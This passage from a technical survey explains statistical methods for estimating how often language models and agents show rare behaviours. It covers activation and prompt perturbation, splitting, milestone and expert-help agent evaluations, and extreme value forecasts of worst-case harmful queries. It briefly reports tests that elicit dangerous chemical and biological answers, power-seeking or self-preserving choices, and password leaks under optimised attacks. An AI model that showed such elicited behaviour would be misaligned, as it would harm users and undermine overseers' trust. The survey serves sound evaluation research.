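Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with 1,024 samples per estimate. Averaged over five runs, the estimates for requests in three categories were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, and two importance samplers did worse on all three. But these events were not very rare (4.7 to 8.6 bits deep). For the two most common, a single run of direct sampling with 1,024 draws would have an error of only 16% to 19%.

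### Perturbing activations and prompts

Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested it on Wu and Hilton's three small models and rare target tokens. The progress measure is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The model outputs the target when this margin is above zero. The margin changes smoothly with the activations, so it has no flat stretches.

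The method records the 512 activations just before the output layer on 65,536 ordinary inputs. It rescales them to remove correlations and assumes, as its *prior*, that each rescaled value independently follows a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Splitting then starts with 2,000 recorded sets of activations. Each round discards the 60% with the lowest margins, copies the rest, and makes 900 small random changes to every copy. The changes follow the prior, and the method rejects any that would take the margin below the current level. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, or about 41 million changes, each of which requires running only the model's output layer.

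GA-AMLS had a lower average squared error in log probability than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, Wu and Hilton's best activation-based method, on all three models. Under Parulekar and Liu's proposed scoring rule, the ranking depends on how heavily one penalises underestimates (see the section on grader errors). Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better when the penalty is heavy, because it tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events.

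GA-AMLS estimates the event's probability under the prior, so if the prior fits badly in the tail, the answer will be wrong however long the method runs. Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimate five times for each of 264 targets, a sample that deliberately included some of the worst cases. For a typical target, the repeats differed by at most about 0.3 bits. The errors varied much more between targets, with a standard deviation of 2.3 to 10.3 bits depending on the model and type of input, so an evaluator who judged the uncertainty from repeated runs would be far too confident.

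Parulekar and Liu attribute some of the most severe underestimates to the prior's tails. They also point out that the method can reach activations that no text would produce. Fitting the prior to real inputs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, perturb the prompt instead, so they only need to send the model prompts and read its answers. Subset simulation works best on continuous quantities that it can change slightly, but a prompt consists of discrete tokens. Their system, RARETRAP, therefore starts from 200 normally distributed random numbers. A fixed formula converts them into 40 points in the space where a small *surrogate* model represents its tokens, and the token nearest each point goes into the prompt. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt.

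Eshra and colleagues looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for extremely repetitive ones. RARETRAP first tries 200 prompts and stops if at least 20 of them succeed. Otherwise it extends the sample to 1,000 prompts, keeps the top 100 as starting points, and makes 900 new calls to the model at each further level.

They ran 40 tests on ten open-weight models, using one of the two behaviours as the event in each test and two surrogates for each model. In 16 tests, the first 200 prompts were enough and no splitting was needed. The rarest event had an estimated probability of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ (11.3 bits), which took 3,700 calls to estimate. They also tested the length of answers from two closed models. The estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3% (6.3 bits) for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ (11.5 bits) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort.

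With 3,700 direct samples, an evaluator would expect only about one success if the success probability were 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. RARETRAP's ideal error at that probability is about 17%. Eshra and colleagues also tested four configurations by direct sampling, and in each one the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They do not claim accuracy for much rarer events, and they warn that ties can bias their estimates. Ties can arise when different random numbers give the same prompt or when two answers have the same length.

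These probabilities apply only to the prompts that RARETRAP constructs. The formula does not ensure that 40 such tokens form a meaningful sentence, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. A different surrogate produces different prompts and can change the result considerably. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of a repetitive answer was 5.0% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another, a difference of nearly six bits. Evaluators can compare models on identical prompts by using the same surrogate, but the results do not measure how often ordinary users would see the behaviour.

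### Splitting or importance sampling

Importance sampling is much more accurate than splitting when a good proposal is available. On the exam, importance sampling with 10,000 simulated students had an error of 1.7%, while splitting with 10,000 papers divided evenly among the six levels in the table would have an error of about 16% at best. But the importance weights can collapse for a long answer or an agent's run. Splitting avoids this problem because it samples every token from the baseline, but it requires a useful measure of progress.

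Either method can miss a route to success and make the event look rarer than it is. Agreement between the two methods is therefore more reassuring than agreement between repeated runs of one, especially if the evaluator chose the proposal and the progress measure independently.

The methods also differ in accuracy when the evaluator redefines the event after sampling, for example because a revised policy counts more answers as harmful. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold and reusing the stories they had already generated. For one prompt, this raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Two importance samplers then gave estimates about 60% too low, which overstated the event's depth in the tail by 1.3 to 1.4 bits. Weighted Ensemble, with groups based on activations, came within about 2% of the reference probability.

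Widening the definition of the event causes trouble for importance sampling because the proposal may rarely produce the newly included answers, as with Yang and colleagues' proposal for the word "connect". Narrowing the definition causes less trouble, since a proposal that covered the old event also covers any part of it.

Weighted Ensemble keeps answers from every group, and their weights are valid for any event. An evaluator can therefore regrade the saved answers for a new event and add up the weights of the successes. Subset simulation allows the same if the evaluator has saved the results from every level, including those the algorithm later discarded. But the copying favoured runs that made progress towards the old event. If the new event has little to do with the old one, the saved runs may be less useful than the same number of direct samples.

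## Milestones and expert help in agent evaluations

An agent is a language model with software that repeatedly prompts it and lets it run commands or use other tools. Evaluators sometimes want to estimate an agent's chance of completing a task, such as breaking into a server, that it has failed on every attempt so far. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers led by Mary Phuong proposed four methods for this, each to be used when the previous one gives no answer. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) examined the two middle methods, milestones and expert help, in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* and found that both usually underestimate the chance of success.

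### The four methods

1. *End-to-end runs.* The agent attempts the whole task many times and the evaluator counts successes. This is direct sampling.
2. *Milestones.* If no run succeeds, the evaluator divides the task into subtasks with a fixed order, starts the agent at each one as if it had finished the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates.
3. *Expert best-of-N.* If the agent never passes some milestone, the evaluator samples N possible continuations each time the agent has to act, and sorts them from most to least probable under the model. An expert picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the agent continues from there.
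4. *A written solution.* If even this fails, the evaluator calculates how probable the model finds the actions in a solution written by a person.

The milestone estimate is the same product as in splitting, with milestones in place of score levels.

Expert help has a price in bits. Choosing the i-th option costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, which is 1 bit for the first option, 2.6 for the second and 6.8 for the tenth. The formula comes from giving the i-th option a prior probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list, and an option with probability π takes −log₂ π bits to specify. If the expert chooses options i₁, i₂, …, iₖ during a run, the estimate is

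p ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1)).

For a written solution, the estimate is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the agent's actions, including any written reasoning, each given everything before it. Tool outputs count as context, so their probabilities aren't included. Like any bound from a single solution, the estimate can be far below the true p.

### What milestones save

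Suppose a task has two steps and the agent passes each step 5% of the time, so it completes the task about once in 400 runs (8.6 bits). In 100 end-to-end runs, about 95 fail at the first step and provide no information about the second. The chance that none of the 100 succeeds is 78%. If the evaluator instead tries each step 100 times, the chance that at least one step has no successes is about 1%. The typical error in the estimated completion rate falls from 200% of the true rate to 65%, so the variance is about 9.6 times smaller. In the researchers' simulation, it was 9.5 times smaller.

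This comparison assumes that 100 trials of each half of the task use the same budget as 100 full runs. If the evaluator stops an end-to-end run as soon as it fails the first step, that budget covers about 190 runs and the advantage is only about fivefold. The advantage grows quickly for rarer events, such as passing all nine one-in-ten steps in the previous section. Højmark and colleagues prove that milestones never increase the variance when each milestone gets as many trials as there would be end-to-end runs.

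### The test on ten tasks

To test whether the estimates are also right on average, they ran GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten tasks that involved running Python code, using a terminal and solving logic and maths problems. They chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which favours milestones. The agent attempted each task from start to finish 100 times and each milestone 100 times, continuing from randomly chosen successful attempts at the previous milestone for later ones. The expert method used three runs per task, with 16 continuations at each step.

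| Task | Milestones | Every step right, in order | Final answer right | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script twice | 2 | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 2 | 20% | 25% | 17.6% | under 0.05% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 3 | 27% | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Debug a program | 2 | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 38% | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
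| Scavenger hunt through folders | 5 | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Volume of freon | 2 | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Food sales spreadsheet | 2 | 73% | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Keep doubling a number | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

When a run counted as a success only if every milestone was right and in order, nine of the ten measured rates fell within the milestone method's 97.5% confidence intervals. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten were above their intervals. Chance could explain two of these, for the Collatz and marathon tasks, because they were close to their intervals and 100 runs measure such rates only to within about four percentage points. But the milestone estimate was below the final-answer rate on all ten tasks, so the method does tend to underestimate that rate.

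On nine of the tasks, the milestone estimate overstates the depth by about one bit or less. The exception is the hardest task, modifying a script twice, where the error is about five bits. Only seven of 100 attempts passed its first milestone, all with poor solutions, and almost none of the continuations from these solutions succeeded. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, which is above the measured rate. An evaluator of a truly rare success would have to choose between these two starting points at every hard milestone, because there would be few or no successful attempts to continue from.

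### Routes that milestones leave out

In splitting, every run that reaches the final level has passed all the earlier ones, but an agent can often complete a task without passing all of the evaluator's milestones. The product of the conditional success rates then estimates only the chance of succeeding through all the milestones, which is only part of p.

The agent can sometimes do the steps in a different order. In one of DeepMind's tasks, the milestone for signing up for an online service came before the one for installing software, though either could be done first. The agent can sometimes also skip a step or guess its result. One of the ten test tasks had a subtask with only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps could still guess it correctly one time in 12. Or the agent may solve the problem in an unexpected way, as when a model worked in marathons per hour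 but the milestone was in kilometres per hour. Sometimes the agent passes a milestone but fails to submit the result, and the grader misses it.

Milestones suit tasks with practically one route, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. Many dangerous tasks can be done in many ways. When an agent debugs a large program or looks for a way into a network, any fixed list of steps will probably leave out some of the ways to succeed.

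### Why the expert estimates are too low

The agent completed the doubling task 96% of the time, a depth of 0.06 bits, but the expert method estimated the success rate at 0.4%, or 8 bits. The formula gives 8 bits if the expert accepts the first option at each of the eight steps, because each step then adds one bit, even if the agent never fails it.

As Højmark and colleagues point out, this also means that no better formula could convert the bits into a probability. Each trivial step added to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds a bit but hardly changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so any formula would give both tasks the same probability even though their success rates differ.

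Hard steps cause a different error. Suppose one continuation in ten makes progress, and the useful ones are in random places on a list long enough to contain at least one. The step should count as 3.3 bits, but the first useful continuation is typically around seventh, which counts as 5.8 bits. As useful continuations become rarer, the typical count approaches twice the correct one, because the estimated probability falls with roughly the square of the position. Averaging the estimated probabilities over many runs would give 0.083, much closer to the correct 0.1, because the expert sometimes finds a useful continuation at the top of the list. Three runs are too few to rely on this average, especially when a task has several hard steps.

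Changing the number of bits assigned to each option wouldn't solve the problem. If useful continuations appear in random positions, only one assignment gives the right average for every success rate: zero bits for the first option and infinitely many for any other. A run then counts only if the agent's first try works at every step, which is the same as direct sampling. The expert therefore has to record more than the position of the first useful option.

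### The Expert Completion Ratio

The same researchers proposed a replacement, the *Expert Completion Ratio*. At each step, the expert counts how many of the N continuations make progress, and the agent continues from the best one. If three of ten make progress, the estimated success rate of that step is about 0.3. The estimate for the task is the product of these rates over all steps, so a trivial step, where nearly every continuation makes progress, now barely lowers it.

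On the same ten tasks, with ten continuations per step and three runs per task, the new method's estimates were always within two bits of the final-answer rate. The original expert method was off by more than seven bits on four tasks. The new method's largest errors were on the freon task, where it estimated 23.9% instead of 91%, and the script task, where it estimated 0.8% instead of 3%.

The method depends on two doubtful assumptions. It counts every continuation the expert rejects as a failure, which makes the estimate too low because the agent might have recovered from some of them. It also assumes that all useful continuations are equally promising, which makes the estimate too high because the agent always continues from the best one. Suppose five of ten continuations are useful, and the best leads to success half the time but the other four only a tenth of the time. The true success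 rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 9%, while the method gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

The assumption about recovery matters more for some kinds of error than for others. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six computer-using agents resumed their own failed runs from points after an error. All had difficulty recovering fully, and one, Kimi-K3, recognised at most 18.5% of the errors. Because the test used only failed runs, it probably leaves out many errors that agents correct easily. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an older coding agent that, after a failed edit, eventually made a successful one 57% of the time.

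The same paper models a run as a series of steps at which an agent can make an error, correct it, or let it ruin the run. Suppose the agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an existing error has a 50% chance per step of being corrected and a 5% chance of ruining the run. Then about 77% of 100-step runs survive, although only 5% contain no errors. Treating every error as fatal would overstate the depth by four bits.

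None of this tests the far tail, because the agents succeeded at least 1% of the time on every task, even under strict grading, and 100 ordinary runs were enough to measure the rates roughly. A task with ten steps that each succeed one time in ten has an overall success probability of one in ten billion, or 33 bits. With ten continuations per step, all ten would fail at any given step with probability 35%, so only about one Expert Completion Ratio run in 73 would get through the whole task, and the others would give an estimate of zero. With 100 continuations per step, nearly every run would finish, but the expert would have to judge a thousand messages per run.

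### Partial progress in newer benchmarks

Newer benchmarks use longer tasks and more models to test whether the product of step success rates predicts success on the whole task. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the logarithm of the predicted success rate divided by the actual one. In base 2, this is the number of bits by which the product understates the depth. For example, if an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the product predicts that it will complete all four 41% of the time. If it actually completes all four only 10% of the time, the product understates the depth by about two bits.

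The error can go either way. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked subtasks that involved sending requests to simulated web services. Multiplying the success rates on separate subtasks gave a predicted success rate of 41.4% for the 20-step chains, but 74.4% of runs succeeded, so the product overstated the depth by 0.85 bits. The grader checked the final result and only the earlier steps that later ones depended on. Half of the successful runs used 14 or fewer tool calls for the 20 nominal subtasks, so agents were probably skipping some. Wan and colleagues also suggest that success is correlated within a run, since a model that copes with the early parts of a service tends to cope with the later ones.

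These results weaken a common argument about long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) calls near-zero completion rates "a mathematical inevitability" when a task has 10 to 20 checkpoints and agents pass each one well below 95% of the time. This is true only if success at one checkpoint is roughly independent of success at the others.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to fix about three related bugs in a row. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when all earlier ones had been correctly repaired for them, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own code. This gap overstates the problem for milestones that start from a human-written solution, because the lower figure includes bugs that came after a failed repair, while the milestone product needs only the success rate after earlier successes. The relevant comparison is between whole chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0%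 of chains with the correct starting points and in 17.0% with their own code, a difference of only 0.23 bits.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of fixed order. It reconstructs 98 milestones, and 109 dependencies between them, from the history of seven software projects. An agent can start a milestone once it has finished those the milestone depends on, so it can complete independent milestones in any order. It still has to reach the same milestones as the original programmers. Scores fell from over 80% on separate milestones to at most 38% in continuous work. These scores reflect both new features that work and old ones that break, so they are not success probabilities and can't go into the product.

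Many benchmarks report partial credit in a form that can't be used to estimate a tail probability. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) grades subtasks with a program, which is much cheaper than paying experts, and takes a weighted average of the results. But an agent that averages 90% might complete every subtask in nine runs out of ten, or miss one subtask in ten on every run and never finish the task. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), one agent passed 89.7% of subtasks but completed only 51.9% of tasks. Evaluators who want to estimate the probability of rare successes should publish which subtasks each run passed, so that others can calculate the conditional rates.

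Newer work on expert help measures its effect on results instead of expressing it in bits. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes finding the least user involvement an agent needs to exceed a chosen success rate. *Memphis* (2026) compares runs with and without a hint in a simulated task where an agent has to get lamps made. The hint told the agent where to buy parts and who could wire them, and it raised one agent's average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps. Comparisons like these are easier to repeat than an expert's choices at every step, but they don't give the probability that the agent would have succeeded alone.

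For some tasks, agents have improved enough that the fallback methods are unnecessary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16 steps and never finished, so its success rate could have been a few per cent or one in a billion. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Three successes in ten put the depth between about 0.6 and 3.9 bits at 95% confidence, without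 any assumptions about the route.

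## Extrapolating the tail with extreme value theory

Extreme value extrapolation fits a curve to the highest scores in an ordinary sample and extends it, so an evaluator can study severe failures without provoking them. Importance sampling and splitting deliberately provoke failures, and Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that doing so may be dangerous even in a test.

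In exchange, the evaluator has to assume that the tail keeps the same form beyond the data.

### Two theorems about the highest scores

The average of many independent draws roughly follows a normal distribution, almost regardless of the distribution they come from. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) reviews two theorems that give similar results for the highest draws.

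The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the distribution of maxima. Suppose we draw n results, keep the highest, and repeat this many times. The maxima get larger as n grows, so we shift and rescale them to keep them comparable. If their distribution then settles into a fixed form, it must be one of three: the Fréchet, which has a heavy tail; the Gumbel, whose tail is exponential; or the reverse Weibull, which has an upper limit.

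The second, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, is about all scores above a high threshold. Under the same condition, the amounts by which scores exceed the threshold approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*, and the approximation improves as the threshold rises. For a threshold u and an excess x, the formula is

P(score > u + x, given score > u) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is the scale, which has the same units as the score, and ξ is the *shape parameter*. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes e^(−x/σ). To get the tail probability, we multiply the right-hand side by the share of all draws above u, which we can estimate by counting.

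The shape ξ determines how much higher a score must be to gain one more bit of depth. Each bit takes a step 2^ξ times as long as the one before. With a shape of zero, every step is about 0.69 scale units. With a shape of 0.2, each step is 15% longer than the last, so very high scores are less improbable than they look. If the shape is negative, the steps shrink and no score can exceed u − σ/ξ. With a shape of −0.05, for example, each step is 3.4% shorter than the last, and infinitely many steps reach only 20 scale units above u. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) uses the same formula to examine whether human lifespan has a maximum.

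### How much the shape matters

Suppose 1% of baseline draws exceed the threshold. A score at the threshold then has a depth of 6.6 bits, and the table shows the total depth of achievements above it.

| Shape | Type of tail | 5 scale units above | 10 scale units above | 20 scale units above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Heavy | 11.6 bits | 14.6 bits | 18.3 bits |
| 0.1 | Heavy | 12.5 bits | 16.6 bits | 22.5 bits |
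| 0 | Exponential | 13.9 bits | 21.1 bits | 35.5 bits |
| −0.05 | Bounded | 14.9 bits | 26.6 bits | Infinite |
| −0.1 | Bounded | 16.6 bits | Infinite | Infinite |

With 10,000 draws, 100 scores exceed the threshold. If the tail is exponential, the highest score is on average about five scale units above the threshold, so the 10-unit column involves extrapolating to about twice that distance.

The usual maximum-likelihood fit estimates the shape ξ with a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. With 100 such scores and a shape near zero, the standard error is about 0.1. An evaluator who estimates a shape of zero therefore can't rule out 0.2 or −0.1, and the depth of an achievement ten units above the threshold could be anything from 14.6 bits to infinity. Distinguishing a shape of zero from −0.05 at two standard errors would take about 1,600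 scores above the threshold, or 160,000 draws.

The scale is uncertain too. Even if we knew the tail was exactly exponential, 100 scores would let us estimate the scale only to within about 10%, which means an error of 1.4 bits at ten units.

The lower end of the range is still useful. If none of the 10,000 draws matched the achievement, the 3/n rule gives a floor of 11.7 bits without any assumption about the tail. Extrapolation that treats the scale as known raises the floor to about 14.6 bits, a gain of about three bits, which is far less than the point estimate of 21.1 bits might suggest.

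### Choosing the threshold

The theorems describe what happens as the threshold rises towards the highest possible score, but an evaluator has to choose a threshold below that score. A low threshold leaves many scores to fit, but they include ordinary results that may not follow the formula. A higher threshold gives a better approximation but leaves fewer scores.

Scores from a normal distribution show how large the first problem can be. The shape of a normal tail approaches zero as the threshold rises, but slowly. A score 6 standard deviations above the mean has a true depth of 29.9 bits. Suppose we try to estimate this depth without knowing that the distribution is normal, but with exact knowledge of the scores above the threshold, so that there is no sampling error. The top 1% of scores start at 2.33 standard deviations and exceed that point by 0.34 on average. An exponential tail with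 this average gives a depth of 22.3 bits. Choosing the shape and scale to match both the average and the spread of the excesses gives a shape of −0.09 and a depth of about 46 bits.

Raising the threshold to the top 1 in 10,000 improves the exponential estimate to 27.0 bits. But getting 100 scores above that threshold takes a million draws.

Evaluators can partly check a threshold using *threshold stability*. If the formula holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold u + v, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξv. Evaluators can therefore refit the curve at several thresholds and look for a range where the estimated shape stays about the same. They can also plot the average excess against the threshold, which should give a straight line wherever the formula holds. *Bayesian threshold selection for extremal models using measures of surprise* (2013) lists both checks among the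 standard diagnostics.

These checks cover only the range of the data. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) points out that a threshold that gives a good fit to the observed scores may not give the best extrapolation to much higher ones. In the normal example, both curves describe most of the top 1% reasonably well, but they differ by 24 bits at the score we care about.

### Forecasting a model's worst queries

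Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, published the main application to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. The paper's method uses the test queries to predict how dangerous the most dangerous query after release will be.

One harmless answer per query would leave no curve to extend, so Jones and colleagues use each query's elicitation probability, which is usually above zero even when the model almost always refuses. The baseline is now the distribution of queries, and the score is a transformed elicitation probability,

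ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The inner logarithm converts the probability to a depth (in natural units instead of bits), and the outer one puts that depth on a scale where each step up of a given size divides the depth by the same factor. An elicitation probability of one in a million scores −2.6, one in a hundred scores −1.5, and one in two scores 0.4. The scale has no upper end, so extending a line along it can never produce a probability above 1.

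Jones and colleagues assume that this score has an exponential tail, which means that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The depth falls from 26.6 bits to 19.9 bits, which is three quarters of its previous value. The line predicts the same ratio for every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. One query in 10,000 should reach 14.9 bits, or 3 × 10⁻⁵, and one in 100,000 should reach 11.2 bits, or 4 × 10⁻⁴.

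Extreme value theory alone doesn't justify the straight line, because it also allows heavy and bounded tails. Jones and colleagues support their choice with an analogy to language model training, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Searching through more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so the worst query might scale in a similar way. They present this as intuition, and the main evidence for the line is that it worked.

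The choice of scale is an assumption. Taking the logarithm of every score preserves the ranking, so each result's true depth doesn't change, but a tail that is straight on one scale will be curved on the other.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes a single run of the model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

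For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is the same as assuming that −ln p is log-normal. Ordinary queries dominate that fit, so the comparison shows how much it helps to fit only the top of the sample. They forecast three quantities, and the table gives the average absolute errors, converted to bits.

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
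|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the new queries | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level | 2.7 | 12.1 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | 4.3 | 8.4 |

For the highest elicitation probability, the average errors correspond to 1.7 powers of ten for the line and 2.4 for the log-normal fit. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 powers of ten, or 11 bits, on average. An evaluator should therefore expect some forecasts to be very bad even though most are fairly good, and won't know which ones are bad.

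Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the line's average error by 0.7 orders of magnitude, but reduced the log-normal fit's average error by less than 0.1. When 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

The second quantity is a tail probability, with queries as the baseline. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when practically no test query had reached the level, so direct sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero. An average error of 2.7 bits is good compared with the methods in earlier sections. The log-normal fit did much worse on this quantity than on the first because a modest error in the height of the tail causes a large error in the estimate of how often queries reach a fixed level.

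The fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harm, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether an answer contained a key term. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming the worst new query would match the worst one already seen. These probabilities were much larger than those for the fixed sentence, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

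They also tested whether 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The average error in estimating the share of prompts that would do so was 3.5 bits, compared with 13.6 for the log-normal fit. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it would do in an open-ended task.

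#### What can bias the line

Jones and colleagues list several limits. A forecast based on only ten scores depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test set. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the best possible estimate of its slope from ten points is typically off by about a third. The test set may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line holds. The forecasts have no error bars. The largest extrapolation was to about a thousand times as many queries, or ten bits beyond the data. Going from a million test queries to billions would be a similar distance, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale.

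Schwarzer and Niekum break the forecast error into parts, one of which is noise with a slight bias. The method places the highest of 1,000 scores at a depth of log₂ 1,001, or 9.97 bits, but the best of 1,000 draws has a depth of 10.8 bits on average, as explained in the first section. Because the method places the top points too shallow, scores seem to rise too quickly with depth, and the forecast risk tends to be too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the worst query were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

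The second part comes from curvature, since the line overestimates the risk if the tail is lighter than exponential and underestimates it if the tail is heavier. The third part appears when later queries include a rare kind that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low.

On real prompts, the parts that lower the forecast outweighed the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, made from 250 others, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude (6 bits), although the second set was only about eight times as large as the first.

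Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution. In practice, the two distributions can differ, because users may find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to whatever it refuses. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have arbitrarily different worst cases once the number of queries is large enough. In one of their experiments, taking the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks raised the squared forecast error 4.5-fold.

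They propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and fine-tune the model so that the line from the test set predicts the worst scores in the deployment set. When a small language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But fine-tuning can also make a model's worst cases more predictable by making them worse. Without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5, so the final method blocks updates that would raise a prompt's risk score. So far it has worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly with scores that depend on a single token.

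#### Better estimates for each query

Angell and colleagues' importance sampler covers any answer that the grader classifies as harmful, so their estimates don't rely on one fixed sentence. To test forecasts from these estimates, they put a random 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests in a test set and the rest in a deployment set.

The forecast is the chance that the worst of n new queries has an elicitation probability above a level τ. If F is the share of test queries at or below τ, this chance is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of the test queries exceed τ, the worst of 100 new ones has a 63% chance of exceeding it. The forecasts closely matched the deployment set at different values of τ.

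This test is much easier than Jones and colleagues'. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every request in the deployment set also appeared, reworded, in the test set. The formula uses the observed shares directly, without fitting a tail, so it gives a probability of zero for any level above the highest test estimate and can't measure anything rarer than about one query in 2,300, or 11 bits. Angell and colleagues say they don't rely on the limit theorems, and suggest that their estimates could be better inputs for Jones and colleagues' line.

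That combination seems worth trying, but errors in the inputs would affect the line. It uses only the ten highest estimates, and some queries will be in the top ten because their estimates are too high. If the importance sampler misses the most likely harmful answers to a query, that query may not make the top ten.

### When the tail changes beyond the data

Extrapolation fails most dangerously when the sample happens to lack a rare component of the distribution. Suppose an agent's scores have an exponential tail, except that one run in 100,000 finds a shortcut and scores more than 20 scale units above the threshold. About 90% of samples of 10,000 runs contain no such run. The evaluator then sees an exponential tail and estimates the depth of a score 20 units above the threshold as 35.5 bits, when the true depth is 16.6 bits. Changing the threshold or testing the fit can't reveal the error,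 because the sample contains no information about the shortcut.

Schwarzer and Niekum built their password experiment around this problem. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model, and the rest were milder. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of the optimised ones, while a deployment set of 891 nearly always contains some.

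Scores with few possible values cause a different problem. In the 20-question exam, the depth is 6.2 bits for ten right answers and 10.1 bits for twelve. A straight line through these points gives 15.9 bits for fifteen right answers and 25.6 bits for twenty, but the true depths are 18.0 and 40 bits. The line also gives 27.6 bits for 21 right answers, although the exam has only 20 questions. A smooth curve can still be a reasonable approximation if the score has many values and the achievement is well below the maximum. But when many results tie at the top score, the limit theorems don't apply, and the evaluator can only count how many results reach that score.

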